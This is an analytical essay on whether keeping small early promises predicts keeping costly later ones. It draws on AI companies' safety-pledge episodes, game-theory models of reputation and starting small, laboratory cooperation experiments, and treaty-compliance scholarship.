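# Does early compliance with low-stakes AI commitments predict behavior when stakes rise?

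## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made a series of public promises about safety. Many are voluntary and easy to keep, such as promises to publish test results, say who did the testing, and write down what the company would do if a model became dangerous. States have made easy promises to one another for much longer, such as to announce military exercises or exchange data about their forces. Some people who work on AI governance think that how parties behave under small early promises predicts how they will behave under large later ones, and that if early breaches have no consequences, agreements with much higher stakes will fail too.

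The strongest version of the claim is that a party that breaks a promise that is very easy to keep will also break one that is very hard to keep, and that letting the early breach pass makes later breaches more likely, both by that party and by everyone who was watching.

### Who makes the claim

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a moratorium on frontier AI development, makes the plainest version of the claim. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in testing. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro with no safety report. In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI concedes that today's models are not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. But if companies may "ignore safety commitments now, when the risks are relatively low", it sees little hope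 of holding them to account once AI systems pose existential threats. Google's head of product for Gemini, however, said the company considered the release "experimental", according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

That August, some 60 British parliamentarians joined in, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). They complained chiefly that Google DeepMind had failed to honour its Seoul commitments, and addressed all their demands to it, but they also worried about the example it set for other companies. If industry leaders treat commitments as optional, they wrote in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), "how can we expect others to take them seriously?"

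A second round followed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. This was the central pledge of its safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capability levels and what the company will do when a model reaches them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that people should now expect more broken promises from Anthropic, and that the change would "weaken the willingness of others to incur costs". Brittney Gallagher expected the rest of the industry to follow Anthropic's lead in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026). By July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were saying that four companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and that this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios reported the finding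 in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk.

The argument is older than AI. In a letter to Congress on Soviet noncompliance (American Presidency Project), Ronald Reagan wrote that no treaty violation could count as "a minor matter", since nobody can have confidence in agreements if a country may pick and choose among their provisions. His spokesman Marlin Fitzwater used nearly the same words in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*. The US Senate voted 93 to 2 to call Soviet violations an important obstacle to new agreements, according to a March 1987 presidential report (Reagan Library, 1987). These statements mainly concern whether to sign further agreements with a violator, and leave largely implicit whether the violator would break the next one.

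Early breaches may lead to stricter rules rather than worse behavior, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025). Wildeford describes voluntary pledges as a normal stage on the way to regulation. Companies try out a practice, and if too few of them follow it, governments can write it into law. Wildeford adds that this works only if governments and the public are paying attention, and that companies can otherwise withdraw whenever they like with few consequences.

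### Commitments and stakes

A party can drop a voluntary commitment without breaking the law, whereas a binding commitment creates a legal duty, whether or not anyone enforces it. By this test, even the 2026 White House accord discussed in Wheeler's *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) is voluntary. Voluntary texts often leave room for revision. In the text recorded in ETO Agora's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies that signed in Seoul state that their approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly. This can make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise or used its right to amend it.

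Verification is how others check whether a party is keeping a commitment, for example through inspectors, satellites or outside auditors. A confidence-building measure is an agreed step, such as notification, data exchange or observation, that makes military activity easier to interpret without limiting weapons.

"Stakes" covers three separate quantities:

- the cost of complying, meaning what a party gives up by keeping its word
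- the gain from cheating, meaning what it would win by breaking its word while others keep theirs
- the harm that a breach does to others

A low-stakes commitment takes little effort to keep, and breaking it does little direct harm, though the party that breaks it can sometimes gain a lot. In most years, announcing a military exercise just takes some paperwork, but when the exercise is cover for an attack, the military gains a great deal by not announcing it.

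A commitment's stakes also have little to do with whether it is legally binding. California's law SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Fortune (2026) reported that when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law, its founder Tyler Johnston called the lapse embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI held that the wording of its own framework was ambiguous. The SB 53 duty is binding but easy to meet, while Anthropic's pledge to pause was voluntary and could have lost the company its place at the frontier.

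Stakes can rise when an old promise becomes harder to keep or when a party makes a new, more demanding one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was talking about the first case when he said, in an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, that the whole point of commitments is being able to rely on them when the environment is unfavourable.

### Three claims in one

The argument as campaigners put it runs together three claims that can be true or false independently.

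The *screening claim* is that early breaches show that a party is unreliable. Screening here means learning from a party's conduct whether it tends to keep its promises.

The *impunity claim* is that getting away with a breach makes a party more likely to commit another.

The *imitation claim* is that other parties, having watched, conclude that breaches are cheap.

Impunity and imitation both involve a precedent effect, which is a change in later conduct caused by how others handled an earlier breach. In screening, the breach only reveals that the party was already unreliable, so there is no precedent effect.

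Economists know this distinction from labour statistics. People who have been unemployed once are more likely to be unemployed again, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, set out two explanations for such patterns. Either the experience changes people, or they differed to begin with. He illustrated these with urns of red and black balls, where drawing red means that the event happens. In one version, each person has an urn with a different mix and puts the ball back after every draw, so past draws help predict future ones without affecting them. In another version, everyone starts with the same urn, and each red draw adds more red balls. The two versions can produce much the same pattern across a population.

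Screening alone can make early breach a good predictor of later breach, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 100 parties sign a low-stakes promise and later a high-stakes one. Fifty are reliable and break any given promise with a probability of 10%. The other fifty are unreliable and break any given promise with a probability of 70%. Nothing that happens to them alters these odds. On average, 40 parties break the low-stakes promise, and 25 of those 40 (62.5%) go on to break the high-stakes one. Of the 60 that kept the low-stakes promise, only 15 (25%) break the high-stakes one. An observer could easily conclude that lax enforcement of the first promise caused the later breaches. But because the odds are fixed, an average of 40 parties would still have broken the high-stakes promise if someone had punished every early violator.

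The distinction matters for policy because punishing early breaches reduces later ones only if the impunity claim or the imitation claim is true. Punishment may still be worthwhile to enforce the early promise itself, for example to get a missing safety report published. But if only the screening claim holds, the sensible response is to use the breach as information when choosing partners, or to insist on stronger verification before relying on that party for anything important.

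Heckman also wrote the problem as an equation. Adapted from employment to breaches, it reads:

d(i,t) = φ(i) + δ · [sum of d(i,t′) over all earlier periods t′] + U(i,t)

Here d(i,t) is 1 if party i commits a breach in period t and 0 otherwise, φ(i) is that party's standing tendency to breach, δ is the effect of each past breach, and U is chance. An analyst who pools many parties and gives them all the same φ will overestimate δ, because parties with a high φ also have long records of breaches. In his data on married women's employment, Heckman found that methods that handled these differences badly greatly overstated the effect of past work. The impunity claim also requires δ to be larger after a breach that others tolerated than after one they punished, a difference his equation does not include.

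Treaty scholars have had a similar argument. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether states comply because a treaty binds them or because of the conditions that led them to sign (screening). Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both constrain and screen. Similarly, evidence for screening does not rule out that an early breach also sets a precedent for later ones.

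The screening claim has its own weakness, because a breach may reflect a flawed promise more than an unreliable party. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, defended the end of the pause pledge partly on this ground. Setting precise danger thresholds years in advance turned out to be extremely hard, and he thought it better to learn this under a voluntary policy than after governments had copied it into law.

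### Four possible histories

A party that makes one early promise and one later, higher-stakes promise will have one of four possible records. The last column gives the number of parties with each record in the example above, where no precedent effect exists.

| Early promise | Later promise | What the history suggests | What it leaves open | Parties out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Fits the screening claim | Whether either promise asked for anything the party would not have done anyway | 45 |
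| Kept | Broken | Early compliance gave false comfort | Whether the party changed, or copied someone else's unpunished breach | 15 |
| Broken | Kept | Counts against screening. Also counts against impunity if others tolerated the early breach, but fits it if they punished the breach | Whether the stakes really rose | 15 |
| Broken | Broken | Fits screening, and fits impunity too if others tolerated the early breach | Whether a firmer response would have changed anything | 25 |

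No single history can settle the question, because all the claims are about likelihoods. Testing them means comparing how often later breaches follow early breaches with how often they follow early compliance, which requires cases from all four rows. Writers warning about appeasement tend to cite cases from the bottom row, but those cases alone cannot show how often a tolerated breach was followed by no further breach.

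A record of keeping easy promises is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an unreliable party may keep them too, for the sake of appearances. When reliable and unreliable parties behave alike, their conduct doesn't show which is which. This is called pooling, and game theorists have formal models of when it happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, holds something close to this view. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that companies promise to do expensive safe things later and "renege as soon as the bill comes due". If so, outsiders can learn very little from the companies' good behaviour before that point.

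### When worse follows a tolerated breach

Escalating noncompliance is a series of increasingly serious breaches by one party, beginning with a tolerated violation (a breach that the other parties know about but neither penalize nor correct). People find this kind of history the most persuasive evidence for the impunity claim, but on its own it proves little, because at least three other causes can produce the same sequence.

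A change of government can make past compliance less informative. If the leaders who commit the grave breach are not the ones whose small breach went unpunished, their predecessors' record is weaker evidence of how they will behave. Heckman also described an urn that fits this case, in which someone replaces a random share of the balls after every draw, whatever the colour drawn. Old draws still carry some information, but less as time passes. A revolution or a lost election can be like replacing most of the balls at once.

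A change in the military balance could also explain a later violation. A state may keep a limit while it is weak and break it once it has the factories to exceed it, or once a neighbour begins to arm. The state then has more to gain from cheating, and might have cheated even if others had punished every earlier lapse.

The third is a program that was secret from the start. If a government decided on the serious breach before anyone had the chance to tolerate the minor one, tolerance cannot have prompted that decision. Outsiders discover the breaches one after another and assume they happened in that order.

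Competition is the obvious rival explanation for AI companies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Gallagher herself puts much of the blame on a market in which any company that pauses loses ground. That pressure could have ended the pause pledge even if every earlier breach in the industry had drawn a penalty. Mowshowitz does point to an earlier episode, in which Anthropic pushed the frontier of AI capabilities after many people had understood that it would not. This makes the company's record "broken, broken" only if the earlier understanding was a promise, which is disputed.

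Better evidence for a precedent effect would be a record of leaders using the weak response to an earlier breach as a reason to commit the next one. Better evidence for imitation would be other parties citing the earlier breach when they relaxed their own conduct. Comparing two similar parties, one punished for a breach and one not, would help test either claim, but such pairs are rare.

Five questions follow for any particular case:

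1. What did the party promise? The answer includes whether the promise was binding, what it cost to keep, and how others could verify it.
2. What did the party breach, and when did it decide to? Breach is often a matter of degree. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored companies on their 2023 pledges from what they had disclosed in public, found an average of 52%.
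3. How did others respond? They may have failed to notice, noticed and said nothing, protested without result, or imposed a real cost. Only a breach that others knew about can count as tolerated.
4. What happened when the stakes rose, and which of the three kinds of stakes was it?
5. What else could explain the later conduct? A change of government, a shift in power or in the market, and a decision that predates the early breach are the first things to rule out.

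## What game theory and laboratory experiments predict

Keeping a promise is good evidence of reliability only if unreliable parties would often have broken it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much this matters.

Suppose that half of all parties are reliable, and that every party makes a small pledge, such as to publish a test report. Reliable parties keep it 95% of the time. Unreliable parties keep it 90% of the time, because publishing a report takes little effort and failing to do so looks bad. Out of 1,000 parties, 925 keep the pledge, and 475 of those are reliable. So seeing a party keep the pledge raises the probability that it is reliable from 50% to only 51%. Of the 75 parties that break the pledge, 25 are reliable, so seeing a party break it lowers the probability to 33%.

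Compliance or breach is much more informative if unreliable parties keep the pledge only 30% of the time. Compliance then raises the probability that a party is reliable to 76%, and a breach lowers it to 7%.

The general rule is easiest to write in odds, meaning the probability that a party is reliable divided by the probability that it is not:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that a reliable party acts this way ÷ chance that an unreliable party does)

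If reliable parties keep a pledge 95% of the time and unreliable parties keep it 90% of the time, compliance multiplies the odds that a party is reliable by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, while a breach multiplies them by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. Starting from even odds, a party that has kept ten such pledges, each independent of the others, has only a 63% probability of being reliable. One breach would then lower that to 46%. Breaking a very easy pledge can therefore be much stronger evidence about a party than keeping one, which partly supports people who treat early breaches as a warning.

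But this depends on reliable parties almost never breaking the pledge, and sometimes they can't avoid it. A small company may not have the staff to write the report, or a government may not have the data it agreed to exchange. The table shows what happens as reliable parties fail more often, still assuming that half of all parties are reliable.

| Reliable parties keep the pledge | Unreliable parties keep the pledge | Probability of reliability after compliance | Probability of reliability after a breach |
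|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 40% | 30% | 57% | 46% |
| 80% | 90% | 47% | 67% |

When reliable parties manage to comply only 40% of the time, a breach is almost no evidence that a party is unreliable, and it can even be evidence of reliability. If unreliable parties take great care over small pledges while reliable but overstretched parties miss one in five, most of the parties that break a pledge are reliable.

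Suppose reliable parties keep a later, costly promise 80% of the time and unreliable parties keep it 20% of the time. An observer who knows nothing about a party should give it a 50% chance of keeping the costly promise. After the party breaks the small pledge, that chance falls to 40% if unreliable parties usually keep small pledges, and to 24% if they usually break them. These numbers are all made up, and the hard part in practice is knowing how often unreliable parties keep small pledges.

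### Why an unreliable party keeps small promises

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) uses game theory to model a party that must choose whether to rely on another without knowing its motives. The other party can show that it is reliable only through its conduct, so it becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate information or useful services. This gives even a party with bad motives a reason to behave well, because credibility is useful to it even if it intends to abuse it. All else being equal, such a party benefits from abusing its credibility when a lot is at stake.

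A little algebra shows how the timing works. Suppose that an unreliable party faces a small promise now, with stakes s₁, and a larger one later, with stakes s₂. Breaking a promise gains it g times the stakes, but after that nobody trusts it again. Keeping a promise costs it c times the stakes. It values later gains at a fraction d of present ones. It will keep the small promise in order to break the large one if

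d · g · s₂ − c · s₁ > g · s₁

which rearranges to

s₂ / s₁ > (g + c) / (d · g)

If g is 2, c is 0.5 and d is 0.9, the right-hand side is about 1.4. An unreliable party of this kind breaks the small promise if the stakes are about to rise by 20%, and keeps it if they are about to double. If they are about to rise tenfold, as they might between publishing a report and halting a profitable project, it will certainly wait to break its word. Reliable and unreliable parties then both keep the small promise, so early compliance shows little about which kind a party is. For much the same reason, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom distrusted high compliance with treaties that require little.

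One response is to raise the stakes slowly. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a long-term partnership in which neither side knows the other's intentions. The partners jointly set the stakes, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray the other. In one equilibrium they start small, and it is the only equilibrium that survives a strong test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate. In a summary of the research project, Watson gave the examples of treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals. Countries rarely make a huge agreement quickly, because a side that followed through would face disaster if the other cheated. Starting small can also tempt a party with nothing to gain from a lasting partnership to cheat at the beginning, when a breach does little damage.

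Raising the stakes slowly gives bad partners less reason to wait, but good partners then spend longer on projects that achieve little. Watson's companion paper *Starting Small and Commitment* is more encouraging. In its best equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and good and bad partners soon begin to behave differently. Two good partners can eventually cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first. The paper contrasts this quick separation with the outcome under the renegotiation test. States and companies can usually reopen their agreements, so it may be unrealistic to expect bad partners to reveal themselves so soon.

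Sometimes neither side wants to expose an unreliable partner. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an adviser who repeatedly gives information to a decision-maker who may be secretly biased. After one biased choice, the adviser never gives useful information again. If the potential bias is large and the decision-maker's initial reputation is bad enough, the stakes start small and grow at just the rate that leaves a biased decision-maker indifferent, in each period, between acting fairly and exploiting the adviser. A biased decision-maker therefore acts fairly some of the time, and its reputation improves with each fair decision.

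The adviser could make a biased decision-maker reveal itself immediately, but prefers not to, because even a biased decision-maker is worth advising while it behaves well. Similarly, a government might benefit from a company's voluntary reports without believing that the company would keep a harder promise. When the potential conflict of interest is larger, the stakes start smaller and grow faster. If the relationship lasts for many periods, the stakes can stay very small for a long time and then rise sharply near the end. Long records of good behaviour at low stakes should therefore appear in the cases where the parties' interests differ most.

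*Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* provides some experimental support for this kind of model. It reports an online experiment that compared equal stakes in every period with three schedules that started small and rose at different speeds. Smaller starting stakes gave the agent a stronger incentive to protect its reputation. The principal, the party relying on the agent, earned more when the stakes started small than when they were equal. So starting small can be a good way to run a relationship even though it gives unreliable partners more reason to look reliable.

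### Moving the stakes to round two

The clearest evidence on pooling comes from *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006), which studies a prisoner's dilemma. In this type of game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the paper's version, each player either cooperates by pushing 3x points to the other player or defects by pulling x points towards themselves. Each gets 3x if both push and x if both pull. If only one pushes, that player gets nothing and the other gets 4x.

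Two players play this game twice. The values of x in the two rounds always add up to 10, but the split varies. For example, if x is 3 in round one and 7 in round two, 70% of the stakes are in round two.

The model assumes that people differ in how much reassurance they need before they cooperate. Each player has a threshold, α, and prefers to cooperate in a single game if the probability that the other player will cooperate is at least α. People with α below 0 always want to cooperate, and people with α above 1 never do. The rest are conditional cooperators. Players know their own threshold but not their partner's.

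In one of Andreoni and Samuelson's examples, the thresholds are spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5. A quarter of people always want to cooperate, a quarter never do, and half want to cooperate only if enough others do. In a single game, everyone with a threshold below 0.5 cooperates. That is half of the population, which is just enough to make a person with a threshold of 0.5 willing to cooperate.

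With two rounds, some people who would defect in a single game cooperate in round one, because doing so makes their partner more likely to cooperate in round two. As more of the stakes move to round two, these people give up less by cooperating in round one and can gain more in round two. In the example, the share of people who cooperate in round one rises from 50% when all the stakes are in round one to 75% when two thirds of the stakes are in round two.

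Up to that point, early cooperation is a good sign. Nobody with a threshold above 1 has cooperated yet, so a pair who both cooperated in round one will both do so again. If even more of the stakes move to round two, people who would never want to cooperate in a single game start cooperating in round one, just to exploit their partners afterwards. Their partners know this and become warier. In the example, if 87.5% of people cooperate in round one, the cutoff for round two becomes two thirds, and only two thirds of those who cooperated will do so again, even after seeing their partner cooperate. If everyone cooperated in round one, it would reveal nothing, and only half would cooperate in round two, the same proportion as in a single game with a stranger.

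In 2002, Andreoni and Samuelson ran the experiment with 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin. Each student played 20 two-round games, never with the same partner twice, for a total of 1,100 games. A computer randomly chose the split of the stakes for each game. The table gives some of their results. The two players' joint earnings could range from 20 to 60 points.

| Share of stakes in round two | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in round two | Average joint earnings |
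|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Andreoni and Samuelson fitted a curve to the data and estimated that joint earnings were highest with 35% of the stakes in round one and 65% in round two. Starting small helped, unless the first round was very small. When round two held 90% of the stakes, players cooperated far more often in round one but earned less overall than at any other split in the table.

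In 232 of the 894 games with something at stake in both rounds, both players cooperated in round one. Only 26 of those pairs (11%) cooperated again in round two. In 127 pairs both players defected, and in the other 79 one player defected while the other cooperated. This happened mostly where the later stakes were large, as the model predicts.

In the same games, a player's early conduct only weakly predicted their later conduct. Of the players who cooperated in round one, 23% cooperated in round two, compared with 17% of those who defected in round one. These figures combine games with different splits. The games with large second rounds had more cooperation early and less later, so early conduct was probably a somewhat better predictor within any one split than in the combined figures.

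The results also count against dividing parties into reliable and unreliable ones. Each student made 40 choices. Only two students cooperated more than 30 times, and none defected every time. Students also cooperated more readily when less was at stake, a tendency that the model does not include. If states or companies behave this way too, many of them will keep a promise only if they don't have to give up too much. Keeping a low-stakes promise then shows only that a party will give up a little to keep its word.

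Economists disagree about why people cooperate early in such games. One theory is that selfish players cooperate to build a reputation, because their opponents think they might be genuinely cooperative. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this theory directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, found that neither reputation building nor altruism alone could explain their experimental results. The motive matters here because altruism in early rounds is likely to last, whereas cooperation to build a reputation should end when the reputation is no longer worth protecting.

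### When players choose the stakes

In practice, the parties to an agreement usually decide how much to put at stake. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson added three sessions in which the players chose the split. Each session had 22 students, and two sessions lasted 20 games and one lasted 40. Before each game, both players named the split they wanted, and the computer picked one without telling them whose it was.

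The best split was almost the same as before, with an estimated 65.6% of the stakes in round two. Students moved towards it as they gained experience. In the shorter sessions, the proportion who on average chose to start small rose from 36% in the first six games to 54% in the last six. In the longer session, it rose from 45% to 64%.

Players who chose their stakes also earned about 10% more in the later games than those whose stakes the computer had set, partly because they chose better splits. But even among games with fairly balanced splits, players who had chosen the stakes earned about 19% more in the second half of the sessions. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that the choice of stakes is a signal. In the later games, players were more likely to cooperate in round one when they could tell that their partner had also asked for a balanced split. The effect did not show up across all the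 games, so the evidence for it is fairly weak. People who ask for balanced splits may also simply differ from those who don't.

If early compliance is a real signal, the promises a party proposes may reveal more about it than whether it keeps the easy ones. Its partners learn something about it if it wants to postpone everything demanding. An earlier version of *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) warned that if too much of the stakes is left for later, early actions become cheap talk, meaning statements that anyone could make without giving anything up.

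### Raising the stakes step by step

Both experiments had only two rounds, so the stakes could change only once. An experiment at Renmin University of China in July 2010 compared gradual increases in stakes with sudden ones. Its 256 participants, mostly students, played a different game in groups of four. In each period, every member received 20 points and chose either to contribute a fixed number of them (the stake) or to contribute nothing. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone did not, the contributors lost their stake. Economists call this a weakest-link game because one person can make the whole group fail.

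The experimenters randomly assigned groups to schedules of stakes. Some groups played for high stakes, usually 14 points, in all 12 periods. Others played for 2 points in the first six periods and then for the high stakes in the rest. For a third set, the stakes rose from 2 to 12 points in steps of 2 before reaching the same high level. There were 18 groups on each schedule, plus 10 more that played for high stakes throughout and got a larger show-up fee.

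In the final period, when everyone played for high stakes, all four members contributed in 61.1% of the groups whose stakes had risen gradually, 33.3% of the groups whose stakes had jumped straight from low to high, and 16.7% of the main set of groups that had played for high stakes throughout.

The groups whose stakes jumped suddenly are the most relevant to early promises. About 70% of them succeeded while the stakes were low, much like the groups on the gradual schedule. When the stakes jumped, their success rate fell at once to 33.3%. The share of individuals who contributed fell by only about 15 percentage points, but a group failed if even one member held back. Over the six high-stakes periods, these groups did not do significantly better than groups that had started with high stakes (p = 0.18), so their early success had no clear benefit. Groups on the gradual schedule clearly did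 better than those with high stakes throughout (p < 0.01), but their advantage over the groups whose stakes jumped was less certain (p = 0.06).

A gradual schedule may work because each success makes people more confident about the next, slightly harder task. In a small follow-up with 24 people, participants' choices closely followed what they expected the others to do, and they changed those expectations after each result.

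But this game lacks the temptation that makes promises hard to keep in the prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who expects the other three to contribute earns the most by contributing too, so the only problem is trust. In Andreoni and Samuelson's game, even a player who is certain that the other will cooperate earns more by defecting. Some international agreements are like the weakest-link game, such as those where every country wants to stamp out a disease and one weak health system could undo the effort. An AI developer that would gain market share while its rivals paused faces something closer to the prisoner's dilemma, where gradual increases may help much less.

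### Does one breach lead to another?

These experiments bear only indirectly on the impunity claim, which critics of lax enforcement often describe as a slippery slope.

Andreoni and Samuelson's data include 319 games with stakes in both rounds in which one player defected and the other cooperated in round one. The defector defected again in 86% of them. This is not clear support for the impunity claim, because most victims did not let the breach pass, and 85% of them defected in round two. In the other 47 games the victim cooperated again, but the defector had to choose before finding out. The game then ended, so the data can't show whether forgiveness encouraged another breach. Some of the defectors would also have defected twice against anyone, as the screening claim implies.

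The weakest-link experiment is a better test for a precedent effect because the experimenters assigned the schedules at random. Groups on different schedules should have contained similar mixtures of people, so the gap between the gradual schedule and high stakes throughout is good evidence that early experience changes later behaviour. Groups that succeeded usually kept succeeding at the same stakes, while groups that failed in one period succeeded in the next less than 20% of the time. However, people who had just seen their group fail had good reason to stop contributing, since they could expect to lose their points. Their loss of confidence in others is weak evidence about whether people who get away with a breach become bolder, especially as members could see only whether all four had contributed, not who had held back.

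After the 12 periods, the experimenters shuffled everyone into new groups, which gave a rough test of whether lessons carry over to strangers. In the first period with their new group, 86.1% of people from the gradual schedule contributed, compared with 73.9% of everyone else. By the next period the difference had disappeared. This fits part of the imitation claim, that people use one group's behavior to predict how others will behave. But they revised those predictions very quickly once they saw how the new group behaved. If governments and companies learn in the same way, the precedent set by one party's breach may matter less than what their own partners do next.

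A direct test of the impunity claim would penalize a random subset of small breaches, then raise the stakes for everyone. None of these experiments did that, so they can't show whether tolerating a breach makes the same party more likely to commit a worse one.

### From students to states and companies

"High stakes" in these experiments means several times a very small amount. The Wisconsin students earned between about $7 and $24 in the 2002 sessions, and the average participant at Renmin earned about $3, enough for a day or two of meals on campus. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* cites earlier results by Holt and Laury suggesting that people's choices between gambles for low or imaginary payoffs are a poor predictor of their choices when the payoffs are higher. That finding concerns attitudes to risk, not promises, but it is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from a few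 dollars to a nuclear arsenal or a company's survival.

The subjects were also individuals who made every decision themselves, whereas states and companies have factions. In the models, a partner's type is fixed, which is doubtful for any organization whose leaders can change.

The rules of these games were much clearer than those of most real agreements. Everyone knew what counted as cooperating, and players in the prisoner's dilemma always found out what their partner had done. States can hide breaches for years, so a clean record is less informative. Companies can argue about what a pledge meant, which makes it harder to agree that a breach has occurred. Real agreements can also include inspections and penalties, which could deter a party that would have cheated in the laboratory. The rates of defection in these games are therefore a poor guide to how often states or companies will break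 their promises.

The experiments may make early compliance look more informative than it is, because the students could not carry a reputation from one game to the next. They were anonymous and changed partners after every game. Governments and large companies are identifiable, and investors, allies and voters can see whether they keep their small public promises. Even an unreliable government or company therefore has more reason to keep such promises than the students did.

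## Whether tolerating violations weakens agreements: the scholarly dispute

Scholars of international law and politics have argued since the early 1990s about how much an unpunished breach harms an agreement. The managerial school treats most breaches as problems that negotiation and practical help can solve. The enforcement school holds that agreements requiring real sacrifice will fail unless violators expect to be punished.

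### Breaches that nobody planned

Chayes and Chayes make the best-known case for the managerial view in *On Compliance* (1993). They think governments rarely weigh a treaty's advantages and disadvantages and then decide to break it, and they attribute most breaches to other causes. The wording may be ambiguous, so that two governments can honestly disagree about what it forbids. A government may lack the money, staff or expertise to comply. Or the treaty may require social and economic changes that take years, so that a government making steady progress looks like a violator in the meantime.

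One of their examples of incapacity involves a low-stakes commitment. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required its members to report their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Four years later, only about half had fully complied with the reporting requirement. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the data without technical help. Their missing reports were therefore poor evidence about whether they would keep the costlier promise to cut consumption.

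Chayes and Chayes conclude that a treaty needs an acceptable level of compliance rather than perfect compliance. They compare it to a highway where the police are content for the average driver to go ten miles an hour over the limit. The acceptable level depends on how much the parties rely on one another's compliance. When reports are not central to a treaty, members tend to treat a missing one as a "technical" lapse. But the Montreal Protocol could not work without accurate data, so its members worked hard to get the reports and had some success.

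This tolerance has limits. Chayes and Chayes think a treaty could plausibly collapse once breaches reach a critical mass, or after one flagrant breach by a major power. They also mention speculation that American silence about earlier Soviet radars set a precedent that encouraged the Soviet Union to build the Krasnoyarsk radar even further from its border.

They want the other parties to respond to breaches by demanding explanations, offering help and dealing with each excuse in turn, until the violator must either comply or openly defy the treaty. This is a form of correction, so their argument defends responding without punishment more than it defends doing nothing.

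The evidence that deliberate breaches are rare is thin. Chayes and Chayes rely largely on general observation, and they concede that nobody can measure the overall level of compliance with treaties. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how to score that record.

### Easy agreements and hard ones

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally comply with treaties and seldom punish violators, but denied that this makes punishment unnecessary.

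They describe a school board member who wants to cut music funding. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than they used to, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. Orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating ones they expect to break.

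The equivalent of musical difficulty is the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and his co-authors illustrate its importance with a model of two states that would each charge 100% tariffs if they had no treaty. A treaty lowers both tariffs, but either state can gain for a while by raising its own again. The other then retaliates by abandoning the treaty for some number of periods. In simplified form, the threat of retaliation deters cheating if

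g ≤ b · (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Here g is the gain from cheating for one period, b is the loss in each period of retaliation, n is the number of those periods, and δ is the value of a gain one period from now compared with the same gain today.

As tariff cuts deepen, g grows faster than b, so retaliation must last longer. With δ at 0.95, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. The sum in brackets never exceeds 19, so retaliation of this kind cannot deter a country from cheating if it gains more than 19 times what it loses in each period of retaliation.

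These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, and the broader argument depends on how many agreements resemble a prisoner's dilemma. Some do not. For example, once states have agreed on a procedure for handling emergencies at sea, no state gains by using a different one. Downs and colleagues admit that their argument "fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas are much rarer than game theorists assume.

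If they are right, a good record on shallow pledges is weak evidence that a company will keep deep ones. A company that promises to publish tests it already publishes gives up nothing by keeping its word, so its compliance doesn't show whether it would keep a promise to delay a profitable product.

### Fifty environmental agreements

The main statistical evidence for the depth argument comes from Downs (1998), *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*. He and two colleagues examined 50 environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, and the other five were too vague to classify.

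They scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth, which was their estimate of how much states' behaviour had changed between its signing and recent published accounts of its effects. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Statistically, variation in one score accounts for about 55% of the variation in the other.

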